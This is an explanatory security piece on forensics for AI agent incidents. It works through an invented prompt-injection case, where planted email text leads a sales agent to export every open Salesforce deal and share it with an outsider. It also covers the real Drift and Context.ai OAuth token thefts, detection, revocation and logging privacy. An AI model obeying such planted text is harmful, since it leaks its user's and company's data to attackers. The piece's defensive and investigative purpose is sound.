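### One incident in four logs

Suppose the saleswoman asks her agent at nine o'clock to prepare her for a meeting. The agent reads an email with planted text, looks up all open deals in Salesforce, copies them into a new Google Doc, shares it with an outsider and emails him the link. Two weeks later, the company investigates. The incident and its times are invented, but the Google log entries follow Google's documentation.

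| Time | Log | What the investigator finds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:01:14 | Google OAuth log | The agent called a method that reads a message | Which message, and its text |
| 09:01:31 | Salesforce Event Monitoring | A query for all open deals, under the saleswoman's name | Why the agent ran it |
| 09:01:52 | Drive log | The agent created a document and shared it with an outsider | Where the text came from |
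| 09:02:05 | Gmail log | A message to the same outsider, sent through the API | Whether she approved it |

The investigator has to infer how these entries fit together:

1. The four entries probably belong to one task, since they share a user and fall within a minute. But a scheduled task running at the same time would leave entries with the same user and application.
2. One of the emails the agent read contained the planted text. The OAuth log doesn't identify it, so the investigator has to search the mailbox, and the agent may have deleted the message.
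3. The planted text led to the query. Meeting preparation normally includes a Salesforce query, but only for one customer, so the request for every open deal is a strong clue.
4. The document's contents came from Salesforce. This is easy to check if the document still exists.
5. The saleswoman neither requested nor approved the sharing. None of the four logs can settle this, so the investigator needs the agent's own history or her word.

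A shared task identifier would settle the first point. The agent's software would create a random number when a task starts and attach it to every call, and each service would log it. Google's list of fields for OAuth calls has no field for this number. A company that sends all its connector calls through software at the tool boundary could add the number there, but this would not cover anything the agent does in a browser.

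An identifier groups events but doesn't show that one caused another. SEAgent's graph of information flow between tools would help with the second, third and fourth points. CaMeL tracks where each value came from, so it could also link the text in the document to the Salesforce query. Both were designed to block actions, but an investigator could use the same information. It would show what the model had read before choosing an action, but wouldn't prove why the model chose it.

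### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens they had stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to copy data from those companies' Salesforce accounts. They used the tokens from their own programs instead of tricking the AI, so they faced no approval prompt. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

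*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the theft. The other dates come from Salesloft and Salesforce's *Security Advisories*.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | Intruders enter Salesloft's GitHub account. They later reach Drift's cloud servers and take customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | They export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
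| 9 August | They open mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 27 and 28 August | Salesforce announces that it has disabled the Drift connection, then all Salesloft integrations |
| 28 August | Google confirms the mail access. It revokes the Drift Email tokens in response |

Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Salesloft at first said that customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised. The first revocation had been too narrow, and the mail tokens apparently remained usable for up to 19 days after the thieves first used them.

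The tokens limited the damage in one respect, since they let the thieves open mail only in accounts connected to Drift, not in other accounts at the same company.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, described in detail how thieves stole data from its Salesforce account. They first logged in on 12 August, took some data the next day, and spent hours studying how the company handled support cases. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft revoked the connection.

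Deleting the job hid the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from other logs. Larsen and colleagues also found that the deletions had not affected the logs. They still advised victims to ask Salesforce for the exact queries, so a customer's own records may not have been enough.

### How much a faster response saves

When data leaks at a steady rate, the loss is roughly

loss ≈ rate × (time to detect + time to revoke)

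until the attacker has everything the agent or token can reach. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that the saleswoman's company has 10,000 customer records. A hijacked agent leaks 200 an hour, and revoking its access takes one hour. If the company detects the leak after 24 hours, it loses 200 × 25 = 5,000 records. If it detects it after two hours, it loses 600.

A thief using a token to export 200,000 records an hour would have all 10,000 in three minutes. Detecting the thief after two hours wouldn't prevent the theft of any of them, but it would still stop the thief from returning for new records or changing old ones.

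The Cloudflare theft was closer to this second case, but the thieves had been in the account for four and a half days before the bulk export. An alert on their first login from an unfamiliar address could have prevented most of the loss. Watching for unusual logins and new applications is therefore more useful than waiting for a large export.

Google lets administrators set alerts on log data and, on some plans, automate responses. The basic alerts for OAuth events can't filter by scope, so they can't single out a new app that requested access to the whole mailbox. Detection.FYI's *First Time Seen Google Workspace OAuth Login from Third-Party Application* describes a rule that flags any application new to a company. It warns of false alarms when a vendor changes its client ID.

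Good logs also reduce the work of an investigation. Cloudflare's logs showed that the thieves had copied the text of support cases but no attachments, which narrowed the search for exposed secrets. Without this evidence, Cloudflare would have had to assume they took everything the token could reach.

### What revocation leaves behind

Revoking a token blocks later calls that use it but doesn't reverse earlier ones. An outsider keeps access to any file that a hijacked agent shared with him, as in Zenity's attack on Drive, and a Salesforce deal that the agent marked as lost keeps that status until someone corrects it.

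| Step | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the connector's token | Further calls with that token | Browser sessions and other apps' tokens |
| End the user's browser sessions | Further use of those sessions | Connector tokens |
| Remove an outsider from a shared file | His access to the original | Any copy he made |
| Restore a changed record | Further use of the false information | Decisions people already based on it |
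| Replace passwords and keys in stolen text | Their later use | Whatever the thief already did with them |

The last step, replacing exposed credentials, can take the most work. The Drift thieves searched the stolen data for passwords and access keys that could open other systems. Larsen warned that organisations still had to replace those credentials after Salesloft revoked the tokens. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it saw no sign of misuse. Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

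After an attack that used planted text, the company also has to remove that text before reconnecting the agent. Otherwise the agent may read the same email and repeat the theft with a new token. On some plans, Google's investigation tool can delete a message from users' mailboxes, which helps if the attacker sent it to several employees. The company should also check for mail filters, instructions in the agent's memory and new app authorisations, any of which could outlast the original session.

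### Context.ai and Vercel

A second theft, disclosed in April 2026, involved an agent product more like the saleswoman's. Context.ai had offered an office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

Context.ai found and stopped an intruder in its cloud systems in March, informed one customer and closed the product. On 19 April, after receiving information from Vercel, it announced that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. This was at least 19 days after it had stopped the intrusion. Closing the servers could not by itself cancel any tokens the intruder had already copied.

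Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and then read customers' stored settings, some of which contained passwords and keys. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then searched its logs more widely and found a few more, as well as some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the incident. It warned customers that deleting their Vercel accounts would not make stolen keys harmless. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, 180 days after disclosing it.

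The case is good evidence that the access one employee grants to an AI tool can expose a company's other systems, but the exact route is less clear. Context.ai says only that the attacker "appears to have used" a stolen token, and neither company explains how the attacker went from using the token to controlling the whole account. Like the Drift breach, this one involved stolen credentials and no reported prompt injection.

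### The privacy cost of logging mail and documents

Logging the full text of everything an agent read would make the four-log incident much easier to solve. It would also copy employees' private correspondence, customers' contracts and sign-in codes into one place. The support cases stolen from Cloudflare contained API tokens, even though Cloudflare never asked customers to put secrets there. A full-text log would also collect secrets unintentionally, giving attackers another valuable target.

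A company can instead log each message's identifier, sender, time and size, along with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text. An investigator who later finds a suspicious email can use the hash to check whether it is the one the agent read. But if the attacker has had the email deleted, the investigator can't recover its text from the hash. Hashing also protects very short texts poorly, since a thief could hash all million possible six-digit codes and see which one matches.

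Keeping the full text of outside messages for a few weeks would be a reasonable compromise, because planted text usually comes from outsiders. These messages can also contain sign-in codes, so few people should have access to them. Google's investigation tool has settings that control whether administrators can view content, whether bulk actions need a reviewer, and whether investigators must justify their actions.

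Even without any message text, the log would show when the saleswoman worked and which customers she looked up. The company should decide before an incident who may search the log and why, so that a record kept for security isn't used to monitor staff. If investigators use an AI agent to search stored messages, it should have no way to send data out, because those messages may still contain the planted text.
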